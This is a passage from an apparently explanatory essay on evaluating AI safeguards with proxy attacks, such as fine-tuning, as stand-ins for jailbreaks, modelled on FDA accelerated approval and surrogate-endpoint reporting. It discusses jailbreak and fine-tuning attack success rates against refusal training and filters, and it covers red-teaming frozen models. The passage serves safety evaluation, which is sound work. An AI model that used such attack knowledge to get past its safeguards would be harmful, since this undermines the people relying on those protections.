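The 10-point figure is a guess, and testing more refusal-trained models would not let us estimate it. Testing a thousand of them would narrow the original interval to 8 to 32 but leave the extra variance unchanged. The slope may change too. An input filter has no effect on fine-tuning, so the line predicts a fall of 2 points no matter how many jailbreaks the filter stops.

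The evaluator therefore has to run jailbreaks on some safeguards from the new class. Suppose the evaluator tests three, with proxy results near 30 points. If the old line applied to them, their average jailbreak result would fall within about 9 points of it 95% of the time. A larger gap would show that the new class needs its own line. A smaller gap would be some evidence that the old line still applies, though a test of three safeguards could easily miss a moderate difference.

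### Accelerated approval

The FDA has used middle-grade surrogates since 1992, when it created accelerated approval during the HIV epidemic. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the agency may approve a drug for a serious disease if it affects a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must then run a confirmatory trial.

The FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial finds no benefit or if the company does not pursue it diligently. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* describes trials that had enrolled no patients more than a year after approval. In 2022 Congress responded to such delays by letting the FDA require that a trial be under way before approval. Companies must also report their progress about every 180 days, according to RAPS, a professional society for drug regulation.

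The FDA had granted 333 accelerated approvals by June 30, 2025 (*CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint*, FDA, 2025). Most are for cancer. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed 167 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still undecided.

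Many decisions come late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) found that 18 of 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed the deadline for their trials. Among the withdrawn uses in Tibau and colleagues' study, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if a confirmatory trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years if not. The groups were small and their times overlapped widely, so starting the trial early may explain only part of the difference.

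The FDA approved Zepzelca for previously treated small cell lung cancer in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* that median survival in the confirmatory trial of 724 people was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy. The FDA withdrew the approval for this use on September 30, 2026, more than six years after granting it.

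Early access has also saved lives. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 178,708 older Americans received cancer drugs early through this route between 2012 and 2020 and together gained about 76,000 years of life. Three of the 90 approved uses accounted for 68% of that gain. Only 45% of the patients received a drug for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% received one for a use that the FDA later withdrew.

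Even a conversion to regular approval may not show that patients live longer. Naci and colleagues cite earlier research that found more than half of accelerated approvals relied on surrogates again at the confirmatory stage. The Institute for Progress criticises the FDA for rarely auditing surrogates it has accepted for years. When a trial fails, the drug is usually withdrawn but the surrogate stays in use. Tumour response, the basis for approving Zepzelca, was the main endpoint for 112 of the 133 cancer uses on which Tibau and colleagues could report a final decision.

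The FDA may be getting stricter about surrogates. In its 2026 draft guidance, it prefers clinical endpoints "when feasible" and treats surrogates as an alternative, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

### Provisional trust in a proxy attack

An evaluator could use a middle-grade proxy on similar terms, with later jailbreaks serving as the confirmatory trial. Before release, the developer would save a frozen copy of the model, including its filters and settings. The evaluator would record the proxy's result, the claim based on it and the date. Whenever someone published or reported a new jailbreak, the evaluator would run it on every frozen copy and log the result, whether or not it worked.

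The evaluator should also decide in advance what counts as a failure. Suppose the claim is that no jailbreak within a novice's means will succeed on more than 30% of 200 requests. The standard error at that rate is about 3 points, so a new jailbreak that succeeded on 36% would probably break the bound. Among dozens of jailbreaks, one might exceed 35% by chance, so the evaluator should retest any apparent exception on fresh requests. If the result repeats, the proxy loses its grade for that class of safeguards, and the developer has to directly test any safeguard that relied on it.

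Unlike in accelerated approval, a failure would count against the proxy as well as the safeguard. It would also help if trust in a proxy expired after, say, six months unless the evaluator had run an agreed number of later jailbreaks. If trust instead lasted until someone withdrew it, an evaluator who ran no new attacks would never find an exception and could keep relying on the proxy.

Running a jailbreak on stored models takes far less time and money than a trial with hundreds of patients, and nobody receives an ineffective treatment. But the log would tend to make old safeguards look stronger than they are, because people design new jailbreaks against current models, and an attack that fails on a frozen model might work after a few changes. Red-teamers should have a fixed amount of time to adapt each promising attack to the frozen models. Developers of closed models would have to store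 the copies securely and let outsiders test them, even after they had stopped selling the models.

### What developers and governments ask for

Current rules on elicitation deal more with how hard evaluators should try to bring out a model's abilities than with what a tampering attack predicts. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation, such as fine-tuning, and to matching the skill of the attackers they are worried about. They also commit to monitoring models after release and to running evaluations with external validity, so that the results hold outside the test. A company that relied on a proxy attack could use the six steps to show external validity, but the code sets no statistical test for a proxy.

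The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and is not a regulator. Here it mainly contributes its expert red-teamers and private attacks, which provide the kind of evidence that step 4 requires.

OpenAI's practice varies with the threat. It used fine-tuning for the open-weight gpt-oss models and held-out prompts for GPT-6 Astra. It also used a helpful-only o3 as a proxy, treating its performance as an upper bound on what jailbreaks could elicit. Later jailbreaks of o3 could show whether that bound holds.

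### What a report should contain

Clinical trials that use a surrogate as their main outcome tend to report larger benefits than trials that measure what matters to patients. *Protocol for the development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison in which treatment effects, measured as odds ratios, were 1.46 times as large in the surrogate trials (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04). Readers therefore need to know when a result rests on a surrogate and how good that surrogate is.

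CONSORT is a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, adapted nine of its items and added two, after surveys of statisticians, doctors, patients, regulators and others. Most of the items carry over to proxy attacks:

| For a trial with a surrogate endpoint | For a test with a proxy attack |
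|---|---|
| Name the surrogate and the outcome it replaces, starting in the abstract | Name the proxy attack and the kind of jailbreak it should predict |
| Give the reason for using a surrogate | Explain why direct tests were not enough |
| Give the evidence for its validity, and for which disease, treatment and patients | Give the grade, and the safeguards, models and subjects behind it |
| State whether the sample size was chosen to detect an effect large enough to predict a benefit | State whether there were enough requests to detect a fall as large as the threshold effect |
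| If the outcome combines several measures, report each one | Report each attack separately, as well as the worst case |
| Discuss whether the trial could have detected harms | Report lost abilities, wrongful refusals and any jailbreak that became easier |
| State plans to study the real outcome | State which later jailbreaks the evaluator will run, and by when |
| State whether participants knew that the trial used a surrogate | Tell customers and regulators that the result is a prediction |
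| Explain how others can obtain the data on both outcomes | Release the proxy and jailbreak results for each safeguard |

As evidence of validity, Manyara and colleagues ask for the slope with its confidence interval, the strength of the association, and a threshold effect or prediction interval. An evaluator should also report the number of independent safeguards, since a reader could mistake 64 checkpoints for 64 safeguards. Reports on proxy attacks also need some items that drug trial reports don't, such as how many attack settings the evaluator tried, how many runs each result comes from, and what the developer knew about the attack beforehand.

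The item on informing participants was the hardest to illustrate. Manyara and colleagues could not find a published trial report that covered it well, so they adapted a passage from a trial protocol. Evaluators may also be tempted to leave the equivalent item out of their reports, because "withstood a fine-tuning attack" sounds more reassuring than a prediction with a wide interval.

For the invented refusal-training safeguard, a short statement of the result might read:

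> Fine-tuning attack F succeeded on 85% of 200 virology requests without the safeguard and 55% with it. Based on results from 12 earlier refusal-training safeguards (slope 0.6, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.94; R² = 0.61), the evaluators predict that the success of jailbreaks like those in the validation set will fall by 20 percentage points (95% prediction interval 6 to 34). This prediction does not apply to other classes of safeguard or give an upper bound on jailbreak success. The evaluators will test the prediction on new jailbreaks for six months and publish every result.
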